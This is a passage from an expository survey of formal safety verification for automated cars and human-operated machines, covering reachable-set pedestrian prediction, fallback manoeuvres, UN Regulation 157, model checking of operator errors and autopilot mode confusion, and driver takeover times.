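4. If the car's positions and the other road users' positions never overlap, the car drives the first part of the path and stores the fallback. If they overlap and the layer finds no other safe path in time, the car carries out the fallback stored in the previous cycle.

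The safety argument is an induction, like the one for the train. The car starts with a verified fallback. In each cycle it either finds a new one or carries out the old one, which already allowed for everything that others could lawfully do in the meantime. Even if the computer fails, the car can carry out the last fallback from a separate memory. The fallback must end in a state that remains safe for as long as necessary, because otherwise the proof would cover only the manoeuvre. Standing still usually meets this requirement, on the assumption that anyone who then drives into the car is at fault.

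Pek and colleagues tested the framework in simulation. In one scenario, another car on a motorway might suddenly change into the automated car's lane, and the layer finds a fallback that uses the hard shoulder. In another, recorded in a city, a pedestrian starts to cross on a red light while the car approaches at 50 km/h, and the fallback avoids a collision. The computations took 16 and 14 milliseconds. The pedestrian broke a traffic rule but not an assumption of the proof, because the prediction included her crossing.

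The fallback makes the car freeze less often, because the proof has to look ahead only as far as the end of the fallback. For anything later, the planner may assume that other cars will continue at constant speed. This assumption will often be wrong, but the car never has to rely on it to avoid a crash. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the resulting trade-off with passenger comfort. A gentler fallback takes longer, so the predicted sets are larger, the planner has to reject more paths, and the car hesitates more. From 10 m/s, a car stops in 1.25 seconds at 8 m/s² but needs 2.5 seconds at 4 m/s², the compromise used in the paper. Another car that can accelerate at 8 m/s² could be up to 6 metres from its expected position after the shorter time and up to 25 metres after the longer.

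This design is still used with newer planners. In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model proposes driving decisions. The system chooses among manoeuvres using the most likely movements of other vehicles, but checks safety using reachable sets. Its guarantee holds as long as other vehicles obey the assumed traffic rules and fit the modelling assumptions, regardless of the quality of the language model's suggestions.

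### When people exceed the limits

Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, spell out what "lawful" means in such a proof. Their default physical limits on acceleration and braking are 8 m/s² for vehicles and 1 m/s² for pedestrians. Following the international convention on road traffic, they also assume that drivers do not reverse, give way where they must, and do not use lanes meant for oncoming traffic. The default prediction allows drivers to exceed the legal speed limit by 20 per cent. Koschi and Althoff expect some people to object that nobody can restrict what others do, and they answer that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than none.

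The method also allows for people the car cannot see. Wherever a road, cycle lane or pavement leaves the area the sensors can cover, the program places a phantom road user if one could affect the car, and predicts what it might do. It assumes a phantom pedestrian may already be moving in any direction at up to 2 m/s. At one simulated intersection, the program created three phantom vehicles, two phantom cyclists and 24 stationary phantom obstacles.

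If someone breaks a limit, the program changes the prediction for that person alone. It switches off a rule that a driver has broken, or raises a speed or acceleration limit to the measured value plus a margin, so that the prediction doesn't exclude behaviour that has already happened. But the car verified its most recently stored fallback under the old limit, so that fallback may no longer be safe. A pedestrian who starts from rest at 1.7 m/s² covers 85 centimetres in the first second, while the default limit allows for only 50 centimetres. If the fallback would have taken the car past her with 20 centimetres to spare, the car may now hit her. When a collision has become inevitable, Koschi and Althoff recommend switching to a separate mode that reduces the harm.

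In March 2019 a BMW test car made four trips along a 17-kilometre route between Unterschleißheim and Munich, while the program predicted the traffic around it, to measure how often road users exceeded the assumed limits. The program had to raise the acceleration limit for 6.9 per cent of the 15,650 pedestrians it detected, and the speed limit of 2 m/s for 5.8 per cent. For motor vehicles, it had to raise the acceleration limit in only 0.03 per cent of cases. The difference makes sense, because tyre grip limits a car's acceleration, whereas 2 m/s is only the speed at which people tend to change from walking to running.

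These percentages do not show how many people really broke the limits, because Koschi and Althoff attribute most violations to measurement error and incomplete maps and do not report the real ones separately. A false violation makes the car more cautious than necessary, whereas a real one can invalidate a proof. The drives were also a weak test of how the method deals with hidden people. The program assumed an unobstructed rectangular view of 100 by 60 metres, so it placed the phantoms at the edge of the rectangle, not behind parked vans. A person drove the car, and the researchers computed safe paths for it afterwards, because they did not yet have official permission for it to follow them on public roads. The program found such paths in almost all situations, even in crowded traffic, but nobody observed how other drivers would have reacted to them.

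A smaller experiment did let the system drive. In a car park, a BMW followed a fixed path at 2 m/s with planning software that ignored pedestrians. When a person stood in the way, the safety layer could not verify the next stretch, so the car carried out its stored braking manoeuvre and stopped. It set off again after the person walked away. For this test the researchers assumed that pedestrians could accelerate at up to 2 m/s², twice their default, which is practical for a car moving so slowly.

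In *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, Koschi, Pek and colleagues use an even lower acceleration limit of 0.6 m/s², taken from labelled video. They checked it against recordings of 11 people walking, and every recorded position lay inside the predicted set. This supports the limit less than it seems to, because the sets also allowed for errors of up to 1.5 m/s in the measured walking speed. Those errors add up to 3 metres over the two-second prediction, compared with 1.2 metres for acceleration, so a pedestrian could accelerate well beyond 0.6 m/s² and still stay inside the set. With better sensors, the sets would shrink and the limit would matter more.

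Koschi and colleagues' traffic rules for pedestrians are more forgiving than a simple ban on entering the road. If a person can no longer stop before the kerb, the program predicts that she will step onto the road. At 1.4 m/s and a deceleration of 0.6 m/s², she needs 1.6 metres to stop, so the car treats someone walking briskly towards the kerb as a possible crosser before she reaches it. Someone standing still at the kerb does not trigger this prediction. They suggest that other software could switch off the rules in advance for cases such as a child playing beside the road. That might help with the children outside a school, but the guarantee would then depend on software that recognises children at play.

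### A prediction that loses confidence

A reachable set treats a pedestrian's sudden leap into the road the same as a step along the pavement, because both are possible. A probability distribution can assign them different probabilities, so the car does not have to stop just because a leap is possible. However, Althoff and Magdici explain in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks* that probabilistic methods can estimate the probability of a collision but cannot prove that a manoeuvre is collision-free. The estimate will also be wrong if the distribution is wrong.

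*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) addresses this weakness with a robot that estimates how well its model fits the person in front of it. In the paper's example, a small drone must cross a room where someone is walking. The drone's model assumes that she wants to reach a known goal by the shortest route. It gives each possible step a score Q, which is higher the more directly the step leads to the goal, and makes the probability of the step proportional to e^(βQ). The model predicts that she will almost always take the best step if β is large, and that she will move at random if β is zero. Fisac and colleagues treat β as the robot's confidence in its own model, whereas other researchers treat it as a measure of how rational the person is. They do so because a person who walks around a puddle that the robot can't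 see isn't being irrational.

The robot considers about ten values of β and uses Bayes' rule to update their probabilities each time it sees the person move. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the goal is 5 metres straight ahead, the person moves one metre at a time in one of four directions, and β is either 10 (high confidence) or 0.05 (low confidence). A step to the left has a probability of about 1.7 in 100,000 if β is 10, and about one in four if β is 0.05. One such step multiplies the odds in favour of low confidence by about 15,000, while a step straight towards the goal multiplies the odds in favour of high confidence by less than four. So the robot loses confidence in the model almost at once and regains it over several steps.

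From these probabilities the robot predicts where the person may be at each future moment, and the prediction spreads out as confidence falls. The robot's own motion has a worst-case bound, because a precomputed controller keeps the drone within a box around its planned position in any wind up to a known limit. The planner adds up the probability that the person will be close enough to collide with a drone anywhere in that box, and rejects any point of the path where the total exceeds 1 per cent. It repeats the calculation as new observations arrive.

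Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people on three walks each and replayed the 48 recordings to a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive drone with two others that kept β fixed at 10 or 0.05. When people walked straight to the goal the drone had been given, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill missing from the drone's map, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance, while both others came closer and took longer. When people walked to a goal the drone had not been given, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster. Because the walks were recordings, the experiment could not show how people respond to a drone, and the model assumes that they do not respond at all.

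The drone with the lowest confidence was not the safest, possibly because its prediction approaches a random walk rather than a worst case. In the four-direction version, someone who moves at random has about a one in a million chance of taking ten steps in a row in one particular direction. People often do this when walking to a goal that the robot's model leaves out. A reachable set would include the place where they end up, but a planner with a 1 per cent threshold would treat it as free. Replanning reduces the danger because the robot observes each step as it happens, but it helps a drone crossing a room at 0.25 m/s more than it helps a car.

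The risk of a path can also exceed the 1 per cent limit, because the planner saves time by counting only the risk at the path's most dangerous moment. If the risk is 1 per cent at each of ten moments, the total could be anywhere from 1 to 10 per cent, but the planner uses 1 per cent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic and rely on replanning to correct it.

### How small risks add up

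Even an accurate threshold gives a weaker guarantee the longer the system runs. Suppose that at each step, provided nothing has gone wrong before, the probability that the model of other people is wrong is at most ε. The probability that it is right for n steps in a row is then at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.0001 and one step per second, this lower bound is about 0.70 after one hour and less than 0.06 after eight. If ε limits only the average chance of an error at each step, and errors may make later errors more likely, the bound after one hour falls to 0.64.

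This is a lower bound on safety, so it does not mean that such a car crashes in 30 per cent of hours. Most prediction errors do no harm, because the person moves away from the car or the car detects the error in time. But the proof does not cover what happens after an error, so any claim beyond the bound needs other evidence. The bound alone would guarantee the human rate of one death per million hours only if ε were about 3 in 10 billion per second. Confirming an error rate that small would bring back the mileage problem that proofs were supposed to avoid, and the people researchers observed would also have to resemble those the car will meet.

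Reachable sets have the same problem. Their ε is the chance that someone exceeds the assumed limits, and Koschi and Althoff's figures suggest that this chance is much larger for pedestrians than for drivers. But a physical limit is easier to check than a whole distribution because it is a single number.

### A road user who reacts

People usually make room for one another. A driver who sees a car signal may slow down to let it in, and pedestrians in a crowd step aside. A model that ignores this will treat the road as blocked when a human driver would see a chance to go. Game models include these reactions by giving each person a set of possible actions and a measure of what they want, such as getting home quickly without a crash, and predicting that each will choose the best reply to what the others do.

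Suppose a car is about to merge in front of another driver. He loses two seconds if he brakes gently and causes a crash if he holds his speed. If he prefers the delay, as nearly everyone does, his best response is to brake, so the merge is safe in the model. The proof therefore guarantees that no collision occurs as long as he sees the car and has the preferences assumed in the model. The prediction is the same whether he dislikes crashes a little or a lot, but it doesn't account for the possibility that he is looking at his phone. If one driver in 10,000 is looking at a phone, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each make ten such merges a day will meet about one distracted driver a day.

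Games can also have more than one stable outcome. When two cars meet at a narrow bridge, either can go first while the other waits, and both outcomes are stable. The theory does not determine which will happen, so the machine and the driver may each expect the other to wait. If a designer avoids this by assuming that the other driver always picks the reply that is worst for the machine, the game turns back into a reachable set and the car freezes again.

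A set-based proof can include some reactions without any theory of what people want. Koschi and Althoff assume that a driver who merges in front of the automated car will leave it enough distance to brake, so the car's own position rules out some of the predicted movements. On multi-lane roads, this frees much of the space ahead. The proof for the right turn in Japan similarly assumes that the oncoming driver will brake for a car already in the crossing area. In *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, Koschi and Althoff also include in the sets how other road users affect each other. For example, a vehicle cannot drive through another that is standing still. This constraint is physical, whereas a merging driver has to cooperate to leave enough distance.

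Reactions can also change over the years. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, warn that a failure rate measured over a million test miles might no longer hold if people drive more aggressively around automated cars once they are used to them. A game model can predict this change, because pushing in becomes people's best reply once they learn that the machine always yields. The spread of automated cars would therefore make a game model out of date if its preferences came from data collected before the cars were common.

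### Assumptions in standards and regulations

If every manufacturer chose its own limits on other people's behaviour, two cars could both be "proved safe" and treat the same pedestrian very differently. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, deals with part of this problem. It sets out the minimum assumptions about reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a safety model for automated driving must include. For a range of common scenarios, it names the quantities that need a bound, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake or how fast a vehicle alongside may move sideways, but it does not prescribe the values. One designer could assume that pedestrians accelerate at up to 0.6 m/s² and another could assume 2 m/s², and both would have bounded the right quantity. In the example of the pedestrian at the kerb, the first designer's car may pass at 0.9 metres, while the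 second's needs 2.4 metres.

UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in January 2021, covers automated lane keeping systems, which control a car's speed and steering within its lane on motorways and similar roads. Such a system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To decide what is preventable, the regulation's guidance uses a numerical model of a competent and careful human driver. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and reaches the full deceleration of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) after a further 0.6 seconds. If a car that is 10 m/s slower cuts in, the driver needs a gap of about 21 metres when she begins to assess the risk. If the gap is shorter, the collision counts as unpreventable by braking.

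For cut-ins, the original text of the regulation requires the system to avoid a collision if the time to collision, when the other car enters the lane, is more than v/12 + 0.35 seconds, where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. At a difference of 10 m/s, this is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 12 metres. The requirement applies only if the other car was visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, which gives the system about 7 more metres of warning. For pedestrians, the original text requires a system travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid a person who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 extended the regulation to speeds of up to 130 km/h and to automatic lane changes.

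The careful driver is a model of the person whom the machine replaces, not of the people around it. Regulators can therefore set a standard by deciding only which dangers a good driver could have handled, rather than everything that others might do. This also avoids the freezing robot problem, since a careful driver does not stop for everyone at the kerb. But the specific test for pedestrians does not cover someone who runs across the road at 10 km/h, although people run across roads often enough for this to be foreseeable. The general duty to avoid preventable collisions still applies, but for that duty the regulation gives engineers no pedestrian speed to use in a proof.

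## Computer-checked models of human operators

Many machines keep their human operator, and a proof about such a machine has to describe what she does with its controls. The careful driver in UN Regulation No. 157, by contrast, is a model of someone the machine replaces. Designers have more influence over an operator than over a pedestrian because they choose what she sees, which buttons she has and what procedure she learns. They can therefore describe the machine and its operator in one model and check them together.

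The usual method is model checking. An engineer describes the machine and the operator as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and a program checks every state the rules can reach. If a state violates the requirement, the program prints the steps that led to it, called a counterexample. If no state does, the requirement holds for every sequence of events in the model.

The simplest model of an operator lets her press any button at any time. If a machine meets its safety requirement under this model, nobody can make it violate that requirement through its controls. But many useful machines cannot meet the requirement this way. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012), in *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking*, give the example of a pilot, who can always crash the aircraft. The model therefore has to exclude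 some possible behaviour, as a driving model does when a pedestrian may leap in any direction. Modellers do this by describing the operator's procedure, her beliefs about the machine, the mental processes behind her actions, or the probabilities of her errors.

### Procedures and slips

A task model breaks a job into activities, and those into single actions, such as pressing a key. Conditions determine when an activity may start, when it may repeat and when it is complete. Human-factors engineers already write such models when they design displays and training, so a formal check can reuse their work. On its own, a task model describes an operator who follows the procedure perfectly, so a successful check shows only that the machine is safe when operated that way.

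Bolton and colleagues add the mistakes automatically. They use the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's classification, which sorts errors by what an observer would see rather than by cause. A person may omit an action, repeat it, jump ahead, go back, or do something unplanned. Their program replaces every action in the task model with a small structure that allows the correct action, no action, a repetition, or any other action the operator could take. These simple errors can combine into more complicated ones, such as doing two steps in the wrong order. A counter limits the total number of errors, because an operator who could make any number of them could again do anything.

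Even a low limit on the number of errors produces many cases. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and the machine has 16 keys, and at each step the operator may skip the key, press it twice, or press one of the 15 wrong keys. There are 170 ways to slip once, 13,005 ways to slip at two different steps, and 589,560 ways to slip at three. In Bolton and colleagues' benchmarks, the number of states grew roughly exponentially with the number of errors allowed. A task of two actions that could overlap in time exhausted the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory when there were 16 possible actions and up to eight errors.

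Their case study is a radiation therapy machine based loosely on the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. It has an electron-beam mode for shallow tissue and an X-ray mode for deeper treatment, which needs a beam current about 100 times as strong. In X-ray mode, a spreader must be in the beam to weaken it and distribute it evenly. The machine must never fire at X-ray power with the spreader out of place. The operator uses five keys: X and E select the mode, Enter confirms the data on the screen, Up goes back a step, and B fires the beam.

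With an operator who made no errors, the program visited 1,648 states in less than a second and found no violation. With one error allowed, it found a counterexample after 44 seconds. The rules of the model show how a single wrong key can be enough:

1. The patient needs the electron beam, but the operator presses X. The machine selects X-ray power and moves the spreader into place.
2. She sees X-ray data on the screen, presses Up to go back, and presses E.
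3. The spreader moves out, but the power stays at the X-ray level for a while before it drops.
4. She confirms the data, which are now correct. If the beam becomes ready before the power has dropped, she presses B and the machine fires an X-ray beam with no spreader.

Only the first key press is a mistake. The operator notices and corrects it exactly as the procedure requires, but the correction creates the danger. Bolton and colleagues then present a design change that prevents the problem.

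Other errors begin with a misjudgement about when to do something. In *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, Bolton and Bass generate errors by letting the operator misapply what she knows about when an activity should start, repeat or end. She may then carry out a whole activity at the wrong moment, even though every key press in it is correct. But the 2012 method leaves out Hollnagel's errors of timing, such as starting an action too late, because its task models do not represent time explicitly. This omission matters much more for someone taking over a moving car than for someone typing at a treatment console, who can usually take another few seconds.

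### What the operator believes

An operator can follow her procedure perfectly and still do the wrong thing if she is mistaken about the machine. Her mental model is her idea of how the machine behaves. Mode confusion occurs when the machine is in a different mode from the one she believes it is in. A model checker can look for mode confusion by running a model of the machine alongside the operator's mental model.

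A very simple autopilot might have two modes, hold and climb, and a button for each. When the aircraft passes a certain waypoint, the autopilot switches from hold to climb by itself. The pilot's mental model has the same two modes, but she believes that only the buttons change them. Each combined state consists of the machine's mode followed by the mode she believes it is in, and the requirement is that the two agree.

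| Combined state (machine / belief) | She presses CLIMB | She presses HOLD | The aircraft passes the waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| hold / hold | climb / climb | hold / hold | **climb / hold** |
| climb / climb | climb / climb | hold / hold | climb / climb |
| climb / hold | climb / climb | hold / hold | climb / hold |

The search starts from hold / hold and tries all three events. The waypoint leads to climb / hold, where the aircraft is climbing but the pilot believes it is level, so the counterexample is one step long. The fourth combination, hold / climb, never occurs. The pilot could restore agreement by pressing either button, but she has no reason to, because she believes the aircraft is doing what she wants.

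The designer could remove the automatic change or make the autopilot ask for confirmation first. A cheaper remedy is to sound a chime at the waypoint and teach pilots what it means. The mental model then includes the missing transition, and the search finds no disagreement. However, this version assumes that the pilot always hears the chime. If the model also allows her to miss it, climb / hold becomes reachable again.

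### An autopilot that climbs past its altitude

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applies this method to an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. The autopilot's pitch mode determines whether the aircraft climbs or stays level, and how it climbs. A separate setting, altitude capture, stops the climb at an altitude the pilot has selected. As the aircraft nears that altitude, the autopilot enters a special pitch mode to level off smoothly and, at the same moment, disarms altitude capture. If the pilot then selects another climbing mode, the aircraft leaves the levelling-off mode and climbs without limit, because capture is no longer armed.

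One captain had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. A tenth of a second after the autopilot began to level off, he turned the wheel that sets the rate of climb. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute. The captain said "Oops, it didn't arm" and intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The only sign that altitude capture was no longer armed was that a small display window had gone blank.

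Rushby's model of this system has four pitch modes, a variable for whether capture is armed, and another for whether the pilot believes it is. In the pilot's mental model, capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude or she switches it off, and there is no levelling-off mode. This omission is not a fault in itself, because an operator doesn't need to know every detail. But she must believe capture is armed exactly when the aircraft is set to stop at the selected altitude, either because capture is armed or because the aircraft is already levelling off.

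In 0.24 seconds, the program found a violation that was the captain's sequence: the pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects a rate of climb. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had found the same problem by examining a formal specification by hand, and had suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft holds its altitude. Rushby made that change and ran the check again. The program found a surprise that their analysis had not reported. A pilot who selects altitude hold during the climb disarms capture without expecting to. Rushby corrected this and found another surprise. If the pilot presses the capture button a second time after the aircraft has begun to level off, she believes she has cancelled the capture, but the aircraft levels off anyway. When he made the button inactive in that mode, the program searched all seven reachable states and found no disagreement.

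He then modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about capture can flip at any time, and the search found many errors. Rushby added a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and assumed that the pilot looks at it before every action. He also required her belief to be correct only immediately after she acts, since this is when a false belief would make her misjudge the result. With these changes, the search found no errors. The proof now depends on the pilot looking at the light rather than on her memory. The weaker requirement would not be enough in the two-mode example above, where a pilot with a false belief is in danger because she does nothing. A driver supervising a partly automated car faces the same danger.

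These models have between 7 and 14 states. Rushby wrote them to explain the method, and he says he has no idea whether his description matches the real DC-9 or MD-88 autopilot. Checking a larger specification can reveal far more problems. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) looked for two kinds of ambiguity in a system with a driver. They found 23 transitions for which the specification did not determine a single result, so two systems built from it could behave differently. They traced these to three major ambiguities. Another 52 transitions violated at least one of their requirements that the system show the driver its internal state.

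A mental model is much harder to check than a machine specification. Modellers can derive one from training material or interviews, but Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, conclude that extracting an accurate one from a real operator remains a challenge. Rushby instead considers it enough to test beliefs that a pilot could plausibly hold. This is reasonable for finding flaws, because a design that misleads a plausible pilot needs attention even if nobody knows how many such pilots there are, but it is not enough for a proof that covers all pilots. Rushby's description of the aircraft is deliberately loose and even allows physically impossible sequences of events, so it tends towards a sound overapproximation. His mental model of the pilot, however, is a single guess that does not cover pilots with different misunderstandings.

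### Thought, workload and probability

Some researchers try to derive errors from the way people think, instead of listing them. A cognitive architecture is a program that simulates perception, memory and decision-making. One called ACT-R represents a driver or pilot as a set of known facts and rules, and roughly every 50 milliseconds it selects a rule that determines the next thought or movement. Such models can reproduce mistakes with a recognisable cause. In the well-known post-completion error, for example, a person achieves her main goal but forgets the last step, such as taking her card from the machine after she has taken her cash.

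However, as Bolton and colleagues note, a cognitive model produces only errors whose causes the modeller has built in. Askarpour (2020), in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics*, adds that ACT-R and a rival architecture, SOAR, have no formal definition that a verification tool could use directly. Someone has to translate and simplify them first, which takes time and training, and the results have been hard to reuse. SOAR also permits only one operation at a time, although a person can signal to a robot while walking towards it. Paul Curzon and Ann Blandford proved that a machine which follows certain design rules prevents a class of plausible errors, but Askarpour objects that their method ignores situations in which the person does make an error.

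Workload and attention are even harder to model. A common theory treats attention as several limited resources, such as seeing, hearing and planning, and predicts that performance drops when tasks demand too much of any one of them. Wang and Pinto report that formal models of workload are still rare. They describe one study that represented a drone and its human team as state machines with workload measures attached, but published no verification results. In another, researchers used a model checker to search small variations of a recorded air traffic simulation for overload and conflicting tasks, then replayed any problems in a more detailed simulator. An upper limit on workload would not be a sufficient requirement, because people with too little to do become bored and also perform worse. There is also no agreed definition of workload to write into a specification. Some critics regard workload,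 trust and complacency as folk psychology, though others defend these concepts with a large body of experiments.

A model can include such factors as probabilities without explaining them. In an invented example, a procedure has 20 steps, and the probability of a slip on each step is 0.1 per cent for a rested operator and 0.5 per cent for a tired one. If slips are independent, the chance of at least one is 2.0 per cent for the rested operator and 9.5 per cent for the tired one. A probabilistic model checker does the same calculation for every path through the combined system to find the probability of a dangerous state. *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior* (Bolton, Zheng and Kang, 2021) extends the checking of task models in this way.

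The accuracy of the calculation depends on the probabilities used. Methods such as CREAM, an established technique for estimating human reliability, assign different error rates to different types of behaviour. Askarpour observes that these estimates depend heavily on the application and on how much reliable data exist for it. The assumption that errors at different steps are independent is also doubtful, because an operator who is tired at one step will probably still be tired at the next. Wang and Pinto compared the formal models in their survey and found little support for representing uncertainty of any kind.

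Even with correct probabilities, engineers must decide which risks to accept. Askarpour suggests that if an activity has a probability far below 0.001 per cent and the hazard it causes is expensive to prevent, engineers could save money by accepting the risk. The words "far below" matter, because at 0.001 per cent per operation, a robot cell that carries out 1,000 operations in a shift would meet the hazard about once in 100 shifts. Fulton and Platzer's rule for driving would not allow engineers to accept the risk, because it requires a proof to cover every possible disturbance, however unlikely.

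### Sharing a task with a robot or a car

A person who works beside an industrial robot is in effect both an operator and a road user, because she gives the robot commands and its arm can hit her. A model of her therefore needs to include her position as well as her place in the procedure. If she omits a step, she may fail to tighten a screw, or she may still be inside the robot's cell when the arm starts to move. Askarpour and colleagues have expressed simple errors of this kind in temporal logic, which describes when events happen, and added them to a model of the whole system. They verify this model against a physical safety requirement.

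Askarpour also reports that adding errors to such models by hand gives too many false results, and suggests weighting the errors by probability. But the data for estimating those probabilities are poor. Mobile phones and GPS can show that a worker crossed the workshop but not how she handed a part to a gripper, and the available video collections mostly show whole-body movements.

Automated driving has a comparable problem when a car asks its driver to take over. *A Rigorous Analysis Template Process to Capture the Safety Properties* (Alotaibi, 2024) analyses an automated lane-centring system, using the driver-assistance program OpenPilot as the practical example. The method combines a systematic search for hazards with Event-B, a formal method in which engineers prove an abstract model and then add detail layer by layer. One of the last layers adds a timer that gives the driver one period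 to intervene before an alert and another after it.

If the car stops safely by itself when the driver's response window ends, the proof does not depend on her, as with the ETCS train. If the car gives up control instead, the proof has to assume that she responds in time. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the car travels 300 metres in a ten-second window. The model can show that the car issues its alert early enough for a ten-second response, but only experiments can show whether ten seconds is realistic.

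Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, go a step further. They learn a model of the driver automatically and then have a program construct a controller that decides how much to intervene. ("HCPS" stands for human-centred cyber-physical systems.) Their driver is an existing ACT-R simulation who follows another car on a single-lane road. She watches the time headway h, which is the gap divided by her own speed, and changes her acceleration by

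Δa = k₁Δh + k₂(h − h\*)Δt,

where h\* is the headway she would like to keep, Δh is the change since she last looked, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that determine how strongly she reacts.

This simulation is too complicated to verify directly, so a learning algorithm, L\*, builds a simpler model from its responses. The algorithm feeds in sequences of headways and records the resulting accelerations and the rules the simulated driver applied to reach them. When two sequences always lead to the same later responses, the algorithm merges them into one state. It then compares the model with the simulated driver on random sequences and refines the model wherever they differ. With four levels of headway, the resulting model had 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each level in each state.

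The next step is to set up a game between the controller and everything it does not control, including the learned driver, the car in front and sensor errors. A tool called UPPAAL searches for a strategy under which the following car never passes the one in front before reaching its destination, whatever the other side does within the model. The resulting controller has three modes. Normally it leaves the driver's acceleration alone. When the headway or the time to collision falls below a warning level, it gives her a hint, and the simulated driver checks the headway again. Below a critical level, it overrides her and brakes.

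UPPAAL found such a strategy, but the guarantee is narrow. The learned driver is deterministic, so in a given state she always responds the same way to the same headway, and the model has no separate response for when she is looking at her phone. The car in front also follows a fixed pattern of speeds. When the controller intervenes, it keeps the acceleration between −3 and −1, presumably in m/s². At 20 m/s, a headway of 1.5 seconds, one of the paper's example thresholds, is a gap of 30 metres. If the leader braked at 8 m/s², it would stop in 25 metres, while the follower would need 67 metres at 3 m/s², and the cars would collide. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover every leader that RSS would have to consider.

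In normal mode, the car should apply the acceleration that the driver chooses. But in the published excerpt from the simulations, two of the three rows that show only this mode have the car accelerating at 1 when the driver has chosen −2 or 0. The paper does not explain this mismatch, though the columns may record different moments.

Hajnorouzi and colleagues describe this as a preliminary evaluation. They planned to run each controller with the full ACT-R driver and learn a better model from any failure, but they did not apply this loop in the study. They also have not tested the controller with people. They point out that such methods usually assume the controller knows the complete state of the game, including the driver's state of mind. A real car can only infer the driver's state of mind from signs such as where the driver is looking.

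A learned driver model is still useful because it allows the controller to wait when the model predicts that the driver will respond in time. Under worst-case braking rules, the controller would always intervene early enough to stop with any driver. The safety proof would then not need a driver model, but the car would constantly brake for the driver. The risk of relying on the model is that the controller will wait for a driver who does not respond as predicted.

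### Finding flaws and ruling them out

Rushby says that he is "performing refutation rather than verification", meaning that he looks for flaws and does not try to prove that there are none. This is the modellers' main reply to the objection that their operators are unrealistic. Test pilots in a simulator are far more realistic, but they have time to try only a small fraction of the possible combinations, whereas a model checker tries them all with a cruder model of the pilot. Rushby argues from experience with computer hardware and communication protocols that searching a simplified model completely usually finds more problems than searching the real system partially. The comparison is encouraging but inexact, because modelling an operator requires guessing what the person believes, and checking a chip involves no such guess. Rushby recommends using model checking in addition to experiments,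 not as a replacement. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) likewise combines an exhaustive search with a simulation of pilots and automation to find surprises early in the design.

A counterexample is strong evidence even if the list of errors is incomplete. The one from the radiation machine needs a single wrong key, and an engineer can test it by pressing the same keys on the real machine. A successful check is much weaker evidence, because it establishes only that no combination of the listed errors, up to the chosen number, leads to a violation. The result is the same whether operators press the wrong key once a day or once in ten years, and it does not cover kinds of error missing from the list. Bolton has written that these techniques can miss critical interactions between people and automation.

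Nobody can complete the list permanently, either. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of the field, notes that engineers can use one model for every robot of a given type but have no model of a "typical" human. People also change as they get used to a machine. They take shortcuts and leave less room around obstacles, so a model that fitted an operator in her first week may not fit her a year later. The review describes very simple models that apply to nearly everyone as a possible way forward. Existing driver-assistance systems, for example, suggest a break when a driver stares or hardly moves her eyes, which amounts to monitoring one assumption about the operator at runtime.

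Finding flaws can still lead to a proof that does not depend on the list of errors. The requirement for the radiation machine covers only the power, the spreader and the beam. If the designers add an interlock that prevents the machine from firing at X-ray power without the spreader, they can check the new design with an operator who presses any key at any time. If it passes, it no longer matters which errors people make or how often. This works because the machine can detect the dangerous combination itself. It does not work for a driver who must notice the lorry that the car's sensors have missed, because no interlock can act on an obstacle that the car has not detected.

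## Experiments that test the assumptions about people

A safety proof for a car that hands control back to its driver needs an assumption about how quickly the driver will respond, and researchers have measured this in hundreds of experimental conditions. They have also studied whether people supervising automated cars keep watching the road, how people behave towards these cars, and how often pedestrians leave the area where a program predicted they would be. Most of these experiments compare averages, for example between two kinds of alarm. But a proof depends on the slowest drivers and the least predictable pedestrians, about whom the data contain much less information.

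### How long drivers take to regain control

The engineering society SAE grades automated driving from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At level 3, the driver may read or watch a film but must take over at the car's request. Her takeover time runs from that request to her first deliberate action. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) note that researchers usually count an action once the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10 per cent.

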